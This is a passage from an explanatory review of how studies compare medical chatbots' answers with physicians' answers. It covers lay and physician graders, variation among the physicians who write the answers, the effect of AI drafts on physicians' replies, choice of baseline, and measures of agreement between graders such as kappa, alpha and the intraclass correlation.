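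Physicians and patients disagreed about particular answers. Of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 16 were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician, mostly because they advised too much or too little treatment or testing, or explained too little. Physicians gave those 16 an average of 3.84 for correctness, against 4.62 for the others, and also found them less useful. Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the rest, which Armbruster and colleagues call alarming. Recognizing some of the problems required specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

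The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A physician who calls an answer harmful will naturally also rate it as less correct, so part of the contrast comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. More than one of the three physicians flagged the answer in only one of the 16 cases. If two of three specialists saw nothing wrong with an answer, it is hard to fault patients for missing the problem.

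### Inaccurate answers that lay people liked

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* by first having physicians sort a language model's answers into high and low accuracy. According to the study's 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 300 people without medical expertise then evaluated those answers and doctors' answers from an online health platform. They couldn't reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, and found the inaccurate ones about as valid, trustworthy and satisfying as the doctors' answers. They were also inclined to follow the inaccurate advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek care they didn't need.

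This is a serious problem for any physician baseline that relies on lay graders alone. By the participants' ratings, a model that gave inaccurate advice would have tied with the doctors. The title attributes the result to too much trust in AI, but the participants didn't know who had written each answer. The more basic problem seems to be that lay people can't tell whether an answer is accurate, whoever wrote it, and have to judge it by how it reads.

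In a small online survey from 2026, 62 adults imagined that a friend had prostate cancer and rated unlabelled answers from physicians, ChatGPT and Claude. They gave the chatbots an average of 4.16 out of 5 and the physicians 3.62. The chatbots' lead was smallest for clarity, at 0.26 points, and largest for seeming accurate and evidence-based, at 0.64, the quality lay people are least able to check. In their comments, participants praised answers that included numbers and risk estimates, and complained about short answers and unexplained jargon.

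The survey also measured health literacy, the ability to find, understand and judge health information. People with higher scores rated the physicians' answers somewhat higher. The correlation between health literacy and the size of a person's preference for AI was −0.18, which was not statistically significant. With only 62 people, by a rough calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to just above zero. More literate readers may well be less impressed by a chatbot's style, but the survey was too small to tell. Participants rated their own literacy, and most rated it fairly high, so the survey provides little evidence about people who struggle with health information.

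### When a doctor is asking

If style impresses lay readers so much, a chatbot might do worse when the recipient is an expert. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of medicines advice in which physicians beat ChatGPT with much shorter answers, used questions from health professionals. The questions were 70 consecutive queries that staff had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in Germany between June and October 2023. Physicians had sent 68 of the 70, and 68 of the 70 concerned a particular patient. Three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience graded the answers. Each doctor's median score for quality of information was 5 out of 5 for the physicians' answers and 2 for ChatGPT's. They preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases.

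The audience could explain some of this. A surgeon who asks whether two medicines interact doesn't need a definition of an interaction or advice to consult a doctor. The surgeon may want answers as short as the physicians', though a patient might find them curt. The scale for quality of information also penalized irrelevant material, and a chatbot that explained the basics to a surgeon would include a lot of it.

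But ChatGPT's worst mistakes would have been wrong for any reader. It described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Depending on the grader, 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers contained wrong information, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians'. The graders partly counted omissions as errors, and the physicians' most important errors were mainly omissions, such as not warning that taking ramipril and potassium together can raise potassium levels too far.

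The separate score for quality of language covered whether the answer suited the professional background of the person asking, so a mismatch with the audience should have shown up there. Two graders put the physicians one point ahead on language and the third saw no difference, whereas the gap in information was three points. This suggests that the audience was a minor factor, but the evidence is weak because the graders agreed about language less than they would have by chance.

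There were other differences from the forum studies. The questions were harder, and more than half involved drugs that reinforce or oppose each other's effects. They were written in German, with medical abbreviations left unexplained, and ChatGPT was still running GPT-3.5. The physicians also had far more time and support than those replying on Reddit. A team of physicians and pharmacists drafted each answer and a senior physician approved it, which the researchers estimate typically took 30 to 120 minutes.

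A Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, which the Hannover researchers discuss, makes it even less likely that the audience explains the Hannover result. The questions in that study also came from clinicians and concerned medicines. Evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as good as or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The evaluators were neither blinded nor independent, so the ratings may overstate how well the chatbots did, but they show that physicians' answers don't always rate higher when the audience is professional. The errors of fact, the difficulty of the questions and the careful review of the answers probably explain most of the Hannover result.

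To measure the effect of the audience, a researcher would have to keep the questions the same and change only the recipient. Physicians and a model could each answer the question about ramipril twice, once for a surgeon and once for the patient. The answer for the surgeon might say to monitor serum potassium. The answer for the patient might explain that the blood pressure tablet can raise potassium and that salt substitutes often contain it, and say when to have a blood test. If the model scored higher on the patient versions and the physicians scored higher on the surgeon versions, the change in ranking would be due to the audience. Physicians may disagree about how far to tailor an answer, so several should write each version.

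### Lay graders who didn't ask the question

In nearly all these studies, the lay graders rated answers on behalf of someone else, as Med-PaLM's did. Each set of questions in the German study covered all five specialties, so a man waiting to have his knee examined might have rated advice about a stranger's baby. To answer "Would this answer have helped you?", he would have to imagine being the worried parent. But he knows only what the post says about the baby, he isn't frightened, and he doesn't have to act on the answer.

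His preference can still show that people like him find one answer clearer, kinder or more believable than another, which matters because advice that people don't understand or believe is unlikely to help them. A lay panel may be the best available judge of wording for a public web page, whose readers are also strangers, but the panel has to resemble those readers. Armbruster and colleagues didn't record education, and they left out anyone who had difficulty understanding complex medical information. Leaving these people out made the ratings more dependable, but they are the ones for whom plain wording matters most.

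Lay graders can also rate an answer as clear without understanding it. A researcher can test understanding by showing them the chemotherapy answer, taking it away, and asking what they would do first and how soon. Someone who gives the answer 5 for clarity and then says "take some paracetamol and see how I feel tomorrow" has not understood it. This test works reasonably well with stand-ins for the intended recipient, provided they read about as well and know about as much.

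The person who asked should judge whether an answer dealt with their worry and whether they could act on it. A service that handles real messages could ask its users both questions a day or two later. Physicians would still need to check the advice for accuracy and harm, because a parent may be grateful to hear that a baby's fever can wait until morning even when that advice is wrong.

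## Variation among the physicians who write the answers

Two physicians given the same fact sheet and the same description of the recipient can still write different answers. For the man on chemotherapy who has a fever, no thermometer and no car, one oncologist might tell him to ring the hospital's night number and follow the nurse's advice. Another might tell him to call an ambulance straight away, because he lives an hour from the hospital. Both answers are defensible, but a grader could easily give one a 5 and the other a 3.

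Most baselines contain only one physician's answer to each question. Suppose 100 physicians each answer a different question and their scores range from 2 to 5. Some of that spread comes from differences between the physicians and some from the questions, which vary in difficulty. To separate the two, researchers need at least two physicians to answer the same question.

### Differences between physicians and within one physician

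The two oncologists differ in content, because they tell the man to do different things. Physicians who agree on content can still differ in emphasis. One might open with the phone number, while another explains infections first and puts the number at the end. They can also differ in caution, meaning how unlikely a danger has to be before they leave it out, and in style, including length, warmth and choice of words. A difference in content may mean that one physician is wrong, whereas a difference in caution often comes from a judgement about how much a patient can take in.

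One physician may also answer the same question differently on a busy day than on a quiet one. To measure this intra-physician variation, a researcher has to ask the question again after the physician has had time to forget the first answer. The result affects how many physicians a study needs. A few physicians could write the whole baseline if one physician's two answers differ as much as answers from two physicians do, because physicians are then largely interchangeable. But if each physician's answers barely change, the differences between physicians are lasting habits, and a baseline written by three physicians mostly reflects the habits of those three.

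Chatbots also vary between runs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) collected repeated chatbot answers to the same health question through the same interface and found that their web pages overlapped by only 17–18% on average.

### Forty messages and three clinicians

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured how well one clinician's reply predicts another's. The researchers, mostly at Dartmouth College, built three test sets from 146,000 exchanges on a US hospital's patient portal, its secure messaging service. Each message came with a summary of the patient's record, so the clinical scenario was fairly detailed. The percentages in the table are estimates from a language model that sorted sentences by purpose.

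| | Real replies | Paid replies to real messages | Paid replies to partly invented messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Writers | 196 clinicians at work | 4 nurses | 1 physician, plus 2 nurses for 40 messages |
| Mean length in words | 55 | 53 | 70 |
| Standard deviation of length | 78 | 32 | 26 |
| Replies that ask about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| Replies that ask about medicines | 2% | 9% | 79% |
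| Replies with a backup plan | 3% | 7% | 56% |

The paid clinicians received $50 for ten replies, which the researchers expected to take about an hour. They were asked to write what they would include if they had unlimited time, on a form with a separate box for each of eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and a backup plan in case the patient got worse. The nurses' paid replies were no longer than real ones, but included questions about symptoms more than four times as often. The messages and writers also differed between the sets, so the difference can't all be attributed to the form. Still, a researcher would conclude that clinicians hardly ever ask questions if the baseline came from the first column, and that they nearly always do if it came from the last.

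The set of real replies involves the most clinicians, but each message has only one reply. The researchers could compare clinicians only on the 40 partly invented messages that the physician and both nurses had answered. They treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another and estimated how much the second clinician would have to change. A judge model took each sentence the second clinician had written and looked for a passage in the draft with the same meaning. If *M* is the number of matches, *A* the number of sentences to add and *D* the number to delete, the score is

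edit-F1 = 2*M* ÷ (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

Suppose a physician would have written four sentences to the man with the fever and receives a colleague's five-sentence reply as a draft. Two of the sentences match, so the physician must add two and delete three. The draft covers half of what the physician wanted (a recall of 0.5), and the physician can keep two fifths of it (a precision of 0.4). The edit-F1 is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. An identical draft would score 1.

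A second version of the score is based only on whether the two replies contain the same themes, regardless of the details. The table shows both versions for clinicians and three models. The two commercial models now have successors.

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1, content | Edit-F1, themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the themes in its prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
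| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS, with the themes in its prompt | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

By this measure, a colleague's reply would save a clinician only about a quarter of the editing. Gemini scored about the same because its drafts covered more of what the clinician wanted to write but also left more to delete. The difference of 0.02 means little, because the researchers scored the models on all 100 messages and the clinicians on 40.

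A score of 0.24 for an experienced colleague is a strong argument against judging a chatbot by how closely its text resembles one physician's, because a second clinician would do badly on the same test.

Agreement varied widely by theme. It was high for asking about symptoms (0.80) and very low for backup plans (0.06). None of the three clinicians gave a backup plan on 47% of the messages, and only one or two did on the rest. This seems to be a deliberate difference in caution, since some clinicians told the researchers that such plans burden patients more than they help. The score for treatment advice was also very low (0.07), but it understates agreement, because all three clinicians left out treatment advice on 93% of the messages and edit-F1 does not count shared omissions.

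In one example, a patient's eyes had itched for weeks. The first clinician asked three questions and suggested an appointment if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The second asked six questions, wanted an appointment in any case, and listed three symptoms that should send the patient to an emergency department. In all three examples in the paper, the first clinician said they were sorry about the patient's "troubling symptoms", and the second asked the same three questions about medicines. The repetition looks like habit, but three selected examples are weak evidence, and nobody answered the same message twice.

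This comparison involved one physician and two nurses, so no pair consists of two physicians. The 0.24 therefore measures variation among clinicians, and two physicians might agree more or less. The form's separate boxes probably also made the replies more similar in theme than free writing would have.

### Specialists and generalists

The small Med-PaLM 2 pilot mentioned earlier tested how training, an obvious source of variation, affects physicians' answers. Singhal and colleagues started with 100 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine in 2017 and 2018, removed 34 that needed information an outsider couldn't have, and had three clinicians choose 20 of the rest. They collected answers to each question from a specialist in the asker's field, a generalist, and Med-PaLM 2, which could search the web. The physicians had no time limit and could use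 any references.

One specialist and 11 generalists then ranked the three answers to each question by usefulness, without knowing who had written them.

| Preference | Specialist graders | Generalist graders |
|---|---|---|
| Model over generalist | 65% | about half |
| Specialist over model | about 60% | about 60% |

Specialists thought the model's answers were more useful than generalists' answers, while generalists saw no difference. Perhaps the specialists noticed gaps in the generalists' answers that other generalists missed. Generalists may also favour answers with reasoning similar to their own. Singhal and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that highly specialised graders matter more as models approach physicians' level.

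The evidence for any difference is weak. Each question had one specialist grader, so 65% is 13 questions out of 20, and a fair coin flipped 20 times lands heads at least 13 times in about 13% of trials. The generalists made many more rankings, but they ranked the same 20 sets of answers.

The graders also judged whether each answer was safe, meaning not wrong enough to harm a patient. The specialist graders judged 17 of the model's 20 answers safe, 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists'. When an answer counted as safe only if more than 80% of the generalist graders judged it so, the counts were 16, 17 and 15. Both groups of graders found the specialists' answers the most useful, but those answers were not clearly safer.

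The pilot had only one specialist and one generalist answer per question, so it compares two levels of training but doesn't measure how much physicians vary within each level. That variation may be large. Even the specialists' answers lost to the model about 40% of the time, and a different specialist might have won some of those comparisons or lost some of the others.

### Tailored or standard answers

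Physicians disagree about whether variation is a fault. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third gave GPT-4o instructions for revising its draft.

| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Revised by instruction |
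|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Mean time in seconds | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| Drafts the doctors changed | none to change | 24% | 35% |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Colleagues who didn't know how each answer was written rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The answers from scratch were only around 15 words long, and the doctors typed them without pay in under a minute. A chatbot would easily beat a baseline made of such answers.

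In group discussions afterwards, some doctors defended tailored answers. One said that advice about swimming depends on where the patient lives, since a villager may swim in a well and a city dweller in a pool. Others wanted standard answers. One pointed out that some surgeons tell patients to return the next day and others the next week, and thought the hospital would want every doctor to say the same thing.

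These doctors were describing different sources of variation. The advice about swimming changes because the patients differ, so a clinical scenario that says where the patient swims would remove most of that variation. The date of the return visit depends on the surgeon, and no amount of detail about the patient would settle it. A researcher who wants to measure variation among physicians therefore has to fix the scenario first, to avoid mistaking sensible tailoring for disagreement.

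The doctors said that starting from a draft made their answers more uniform. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues couldn't measure the effect because each question had only one answer of each type, but the editing rate gives a rough idea of its size. If two doctors received the same drafts and each left 76% of them untouched, independently of each other, 58% of their answers would be identical word for word. The real share would probably be higher, because doctors tend to object to the same bad drafts. One draft stated that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye, and both doctors who received it made a correction.

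### How drafts change physicians' replies

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) measured how much more similar physicians' replies become when they start from a draft. They used GPT-4 to write 100 messages from invented cancer patients, each with a clinical scenario, and an oncologist corrected them. Six radiation oncologists first replied as they normally would, and later edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. Each answered 26 messages both ways, so 56 of the messages had replies from two physicians.

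Two other physicians recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as an instruction to come in urgently or advice on self-care. Without drafts, agreement between the physicians who wrote the replies was poor, with an average kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With drafts, it rose to 0.52. The figure without drafts matters more for a physician baseline because it shows that one physician's reply was almost no guide to what another would include, even though they shared a specialty and answered the same scenario.

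The drafts also changed what the physicians wrote. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the physicians' earlier replies to the same messages. GPT-4's drafts contained more education, self-care advice and backup plans than the physicians' own replies, and fewer instructions to come in for an examination. If the physicians had used the drafts only to phrase their own decisions, they would probably have restored those instructions when editing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians partly adopted GPT-4's assessment instead.

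Relying on the draft makes physicians' answers more consistent, but it is risky when the draft is wrong. In 11 of 156 survey responses, the physicians judged that the GPT-4 draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Usually GPT-4 had got the urgency of the situation wrong, and advice about urgency was also what the drafts tended to replace in the physicians' own answers.

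### AI help that nobody discloses

Undisclosed AI help can make a model's lead over physicians look smaller than it is. Suppose physicians working alone average 3.5, the model under test averages 4.1, and a quarter of the answers physicians submit are unedited text from that model. The baseline rises to 3.65, and the model's lead falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The spread among the physicians also shrinks, so they appear to agree more than they do. If the study scores the model by how closely it resembles the physicians' answers, the copied text raises the model's score.

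AI help doesn't always raise a baseline, because the quality of the drafts varies. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing their source. Drafts from the drafting tool in Epic's record system averaged 2.95 out of 5, while those from two systems that a hospital ran itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the better drafts needed less editing. As drafts improve, physicians may therefore change less of the text, and their replies may become harder to tell apart.

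In 2026, 19% of physicians surveyed for the American Medical Association's *Physician AI sentiment report* drafted portal replies with AI, up from 9% in 2024. The share of replies drafted with AI could be quite different. At a Dutch hospital that offered drafts for 16 weeks, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials at other hospitals seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them.

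AI drafts that physicians have edited are still hard to recognise. In one case from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician sent the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added a second paragraph with details about the patient. A grader would reasonably take the second paragraph as proof that a person had written the whole reply.

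A researcher who collects replies from a portal can ask the hospital which ones began as AI drafts, since the Dutch hospital's software recorded this. Older replies are less likely to have begun that way. Seegmiller and colleagues' real replies probably include few that did, because they end in September 2024 and come from a hospital that was slow to adopt these tools. With recruited physicians, a researcher can forbid AI but can't easily enforce this if they write at home. Having them type in a window that records pasted text would help. Physicians who edit drafts every day may also start to write like them, and neither precaution addresses this. One of the Indian ophthalmologists said that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

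AI-assisted answers are a good baseline if the study labels them as such, and in a few years they may be more relevant than unassisted answers.

### A random physician, the median and the best

When a study has several physician answers to each question, the researcher has to decide whether to compare the model with a physician chosen at random, the median of the group or the best answer. In the earlier example, where five physicians score 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, a model that scores 4 is above the average, equal to the median and below the best. Compared with a physician chosen at random, it has a 40% chance of scoring higher, a 40% chance of tying and a 20% chance of scoring lower.

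A model's chance of outscoring physicians can vary greatly depending on whether it is compared with one physician chosen at random, the best of a group or the group's median. Suppose physicians' scores on a question follow a normal distribution and the model scores half a standard deviation above their mean. About 69% of physicians score lower than the model, so it has a 69% chance of beating one chosen at random. To beat the best of five, it has to beat all five, which has a probability of 0.69⁵, or about 16%. To beat the median of five, it has to beat at least three, which happens about 83% of the time.

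| Physicians per question | Model beats one at random | Model beats the median | Model beats the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% | 33% |
| 5 | 69% | 83% | 16% |
| 9 | 69% | 89% | 4% |

The model and the physicians are equally good in every row. Yet in the last row, the model beats the typical physician on nearly nine questions in ten, and at least one physician beats the model on 96% of questions. Either result could be reported accurately in a press release. To have an even chance of beating the best of five physicians, the model would have to score about 1.1 standard deviations above the physicians' mean.

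These figures assume that the five physicians' scores are independent and free of error. In practice, graders also disagree with each other, which particularly affects the best-of-five bar. The highest of five scores usually belongs to a good answer that also had a lenient grader, so the bar overstates the quality of the best answer. A researcher can avoid most of this bias by choosing the best answer with one set of graders and scoring it with another.

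A randomly chosen physician is the right baseline for the claim that a model writes better answers than a patient would usually get, because a patient who sends a message gets one physician's reply, good or bad. The median is less suitable because it discards the worst answers, which some patients would receive. It makes more sense when the alternative to the model is a panel that discusses each case and settles on a middle view.

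The best of several answers is a demanding bar, and it doesn't correspond to any actual physician. The best answer may be the paediatrician's on a question about fever and the cardiologist's on a question about chest pain. Falling short of this bar is not a serious mark against a model, since each of the five physicians would also fall short of it on most questions. Unlike the other two bars, it shows how much room for improvement remains. A study with only one answer per question can use only the random bar.

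### Measuring a model against a group

Researchers can also ask whether a model differs from physicians more than physicians differ from each other. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this for diagnoses. Seven resident physicians read 360 written conversations between a patient and either a doctor or a chatbot. An actor or a colleague usually played the patient. For each conversation, the seven physicians and eight language models each listed three possible diagnoses.

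The researchers first calculated how well each pair of lists agreed. Their "recall" is the share of cases in which two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. Their "precision" is the share of all possible pairings between the two lists that match, which means nine pairings when each list has three diagnoses. They then compared the model's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other, in two ways:

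average ratio = model's mean agreement with the physicians ÷ mean agreement between pairs of physicians

optimistic ratio = model's highest agreement with any physician ÷ lowest agreement between any two physicians

Suppose the three possible pairs of three physicians agree in 50%, 60% and 70% of cases, and a model agrees with the individual physicians in 55%, 65% and 75%. The average ratio is 65 ÷ 60, or 1.08, so on average the model agrees with the physicians slightly more often than they agree with each other. The optimistic ratio divides the model's highest rate by the physicians' lowest, which gives 75 ÷ 50, or 1.5.

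Kopanichuk and colleagues blend the two ratios with a "hardness" setting, *H*, that runs from 0 to 1. The numerator is (1 − *H*) times the model's highest agreement plus *H* times its mean agreement, and the denominator is (1 − *H*) times the physicians' lowest agreement plus *H* times their mean agreement. Setting *H* to 0 gives the optimistic ratio, and setting it to 1 gives the average ratio. At 0.5, the model in the example gets 70 ÷ 55, or 1.27.

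The optimistic ratio is meant as a pass mark for joining the group, but it is very lenient because it compares the model's best match with the physicians' worst. Adding a physician can raise the model's best match or lower the physicians' worst, but never the reverse, so a model can pass simply because the panel has grown. The average ratio doesn't have this problem.

On recall, six of the eight models had an average ratio above 1. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest, at 1.16, and its ratio for precision on the first diagnosis was 1.15. A model can score above 1 without diagnosing better than the physicians if it gives the most common answer. Suppose 60% of physicians name one disease and 40% name another. Two physicians chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always names the more popular disease agrees with 60% of them, which gives a ratio of 1.15 (0.6 / 0.52), even if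 the other disease is always correct.

The researchers could have tested for this, because in half of the conversations the person playing the patient knew which disease the patient was supposed to have, but they compared the models only with the physicians. The software that decided whether two diagnoses matched was right in 98% of test cases but gave some odd results. In one printed example, it treated pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition, as the same diagnosis.

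Kopanichuk and colleagues argue that physicians differ so much that a model's score can change several-fold depending on which one is the reference. The spread appears smaller in their own recall figures. Llama-405B had an average ratio of 0.92 and an optimistic ratio below 1, which is possible only if the two physicians who agreed least still agreed about 92% as often as the average pair. The choice of physician may matter more for precision, which is a stricter test.

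The average ratio works for any measure of agreement, including edit-F1, so researchers could use it for written answers. In the Dartmouth data, Gemini's content score of 0.26 against the clinicians' 0.24 gives a ratio of about 1.08, and the theme scores give 1.03. By this measure, Gemini's replies were about as close to a clinician's as another clinician's were. But a reply that differs from all the physicians' replies could be a dangerous mistake or an improvement, and only a grader can decide which.

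## Disagreement among the physicians who grade the answers

One physician may grade an unusual answer as a dangerous mistake while another grades it as an improvement. This disagreement is separate from the variation in what physicians write. The two oncologists who would give the man with a fever different instructions might each accept the other's answer, and two physicians who would write nearly the same reply might disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

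A study with one grader per answer can't measure grader disagreement. Studies with more graders usually report at least one of percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. If two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail, their percent agreement is the number of answers they mark the same way.

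| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 69 | 8 | 77 |
| A fails | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, or 84%. But two people who both pass most answers will often agree even if neither reads anything. If each passed 77% at random, both would pass 59.3% of the answers (0.77²) and both would fail 5.3% (0.23²), so they would agree on 64.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 35.4% they achieved:

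kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.840 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.55

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. Researchers often call a value between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". Landis and Koch, who proposed these labels, said the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child-care centres.

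Kappa also depends heavily on the share of answers that pass. In the next table, the two physicians agree on 84% of answers throughout, and only the pass rate changes.

| Share each physician passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.68 |
| 77% | 64.6% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.11 |
| 92% | 85.3% | −0.09 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Because of it, Geijer, Båth and Wessman warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, 2025). The kappa for Med-PaLM 2's graders, who passed most answers on most points, is therefore hard to compare with other graders' kappas.

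The low values reflect real disagreement about which answers are bad, not just a quirk of the formula. In the bottom row, each physician fails eight answers, but they never fail the same one. Agreement about bad answers matters most in a study of safety, and these two physicians have shown none. They agree 84% of the time only because both pass most answers.

Two alternatives are less sensitive to the pass rate. Prevalence-adjusted kappa is twice the percent agreement minus one, which gives 0.68 in every row. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.75 for the original 100 answers. The same grades can produce 0.55, 0.68 or 0.75, depending on the statistic. Geijer and colleagues add that the usual labels for kappa don't apply to AC1. Readers would learn more from a small table of who passed and failed what, like the first one above, than from any of these numbers.

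*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three physicians compared simulated patients, rather than answers, in 41 scenarios. Their kappa was −0.06 even though they often agreed. Most of their preferences went to the same simulator, which raised chance agreement. One physician, a gastroenterologist, also declined to choose in 22 scenarios, mostly ones outside gastroenterology, and marked them "comparable". Agreement rose sharply on the other 19, so the overall kappa is a poor measure of how much the physicians' views conflicted.

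*Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) had a similar problem when medical students graded AI answers to patients' questions about hospital stays. Nearly all the answers got the same label on two of the points they graded, so the paper reports raw agreement alongside kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa handles only two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number, and it still works when some graders skip some answers. It starts from disagreement:

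alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 answers above, alpha is 1 − (0.160 ÷ 0.354), or 0.55, the same as kappa. When graders use a rating scale, alpha can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. With squared distances, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Alpha does not show whether graders disagree because one is always stricter or because they differ unpredictably.

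For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variance in the scores (their spread, based on squared distances from the mean) that comes from differences between the answers that the graders agree on. The rest comes from the graders. The intraclass correlation has several versions, and a result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one they used.

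Suppose one grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation ignores the constant one-point gap and is 1. The "absolute agreement" version penalises the gap and is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value well above the absolute one indicates a systematic difference between graders. That difference does little harm if both graders score the model's answers and the physicians' answers, but it could decide the result if one grader scored only the model's answers and the other only the physicians'.

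Studies can also report either the reliability of a single grader or that of several graders' average. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts graded answers to real clinical cases. For medical advice, the reported correlation for the five experts' average was 0.926 for the AI models' answers and 0.766 for the doctors'. By the standard conversion, the figures for a single expert would be about 0.71 and 0.40, so one expert's score for a doctor's advice would be rather unreliable.

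The correlation between the experts' grades was lower for the doctors' answers than for the AI models' answers, which suggests but doesn't establish that the experts agreed less about the doctors. If the models ranged from very good to very poor while the doctors were all about equally good, the correlation would be higher for the models even if the experts graded both equally carefully.

### Ten physicians and 200 questions

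In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians grade the same answers to 200 exam-style questions. Each question was a sentence with one gap, which five language models had each filled with a medical term. The physicians marked each term correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They worked separately and could see a reference answer.

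Across all 45 pairs of physicians, percent agreement averaged 84.1% and kappa averaged 0.612. Alpha for the whole panel was 0.598. The percent agreement is almost the same as in the example of 100 answers, but kappa is a little higher because right and wrong answers were more evenly balanced for some of the models.

The kappa paradox also appears within the study. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618 against 0.656). Only about 14% of the 4B model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked nearly every answer incorrect would have agreed most of the time by chance.

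Agreement was about as easy to reach here as it can be in a study of free-text answers, because the physicians had only a single term to check and could see a reference answer on the screen. When the same physicians rated the questions as easy, medium or hard, alpha was only 0.208. Agreement on whether a page of advice is complete or reassuring enough would probably fall between the levels for those two tasks.

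Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, which raised the average kappa from 0.612 to 0.709. A majority is easier to agree with than an individual because it smooths out personal quirks. The best automated grader in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which puts it about level with the physicians. Comparing it with 0.612 would make it seem better than them.

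### The HealthBench grades

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, provides a much larger set of grades, in which physicians judged whether a reply met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, each case being one criterion applied to one reply.

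Physicians judged the criterion met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so the earlier formula gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the German figure.

The 22.5% reflects variation in how the physicians graded existing replies. Their grades don't show how differently they would have answered the patients themselves, so a researcher can't use the figure to estimate how much a baseline would change if other physicians had written it.

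Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the grades, with "met" counted as 1 and "not met" as 0, into three variance components.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual (everything else) | 81.8% |

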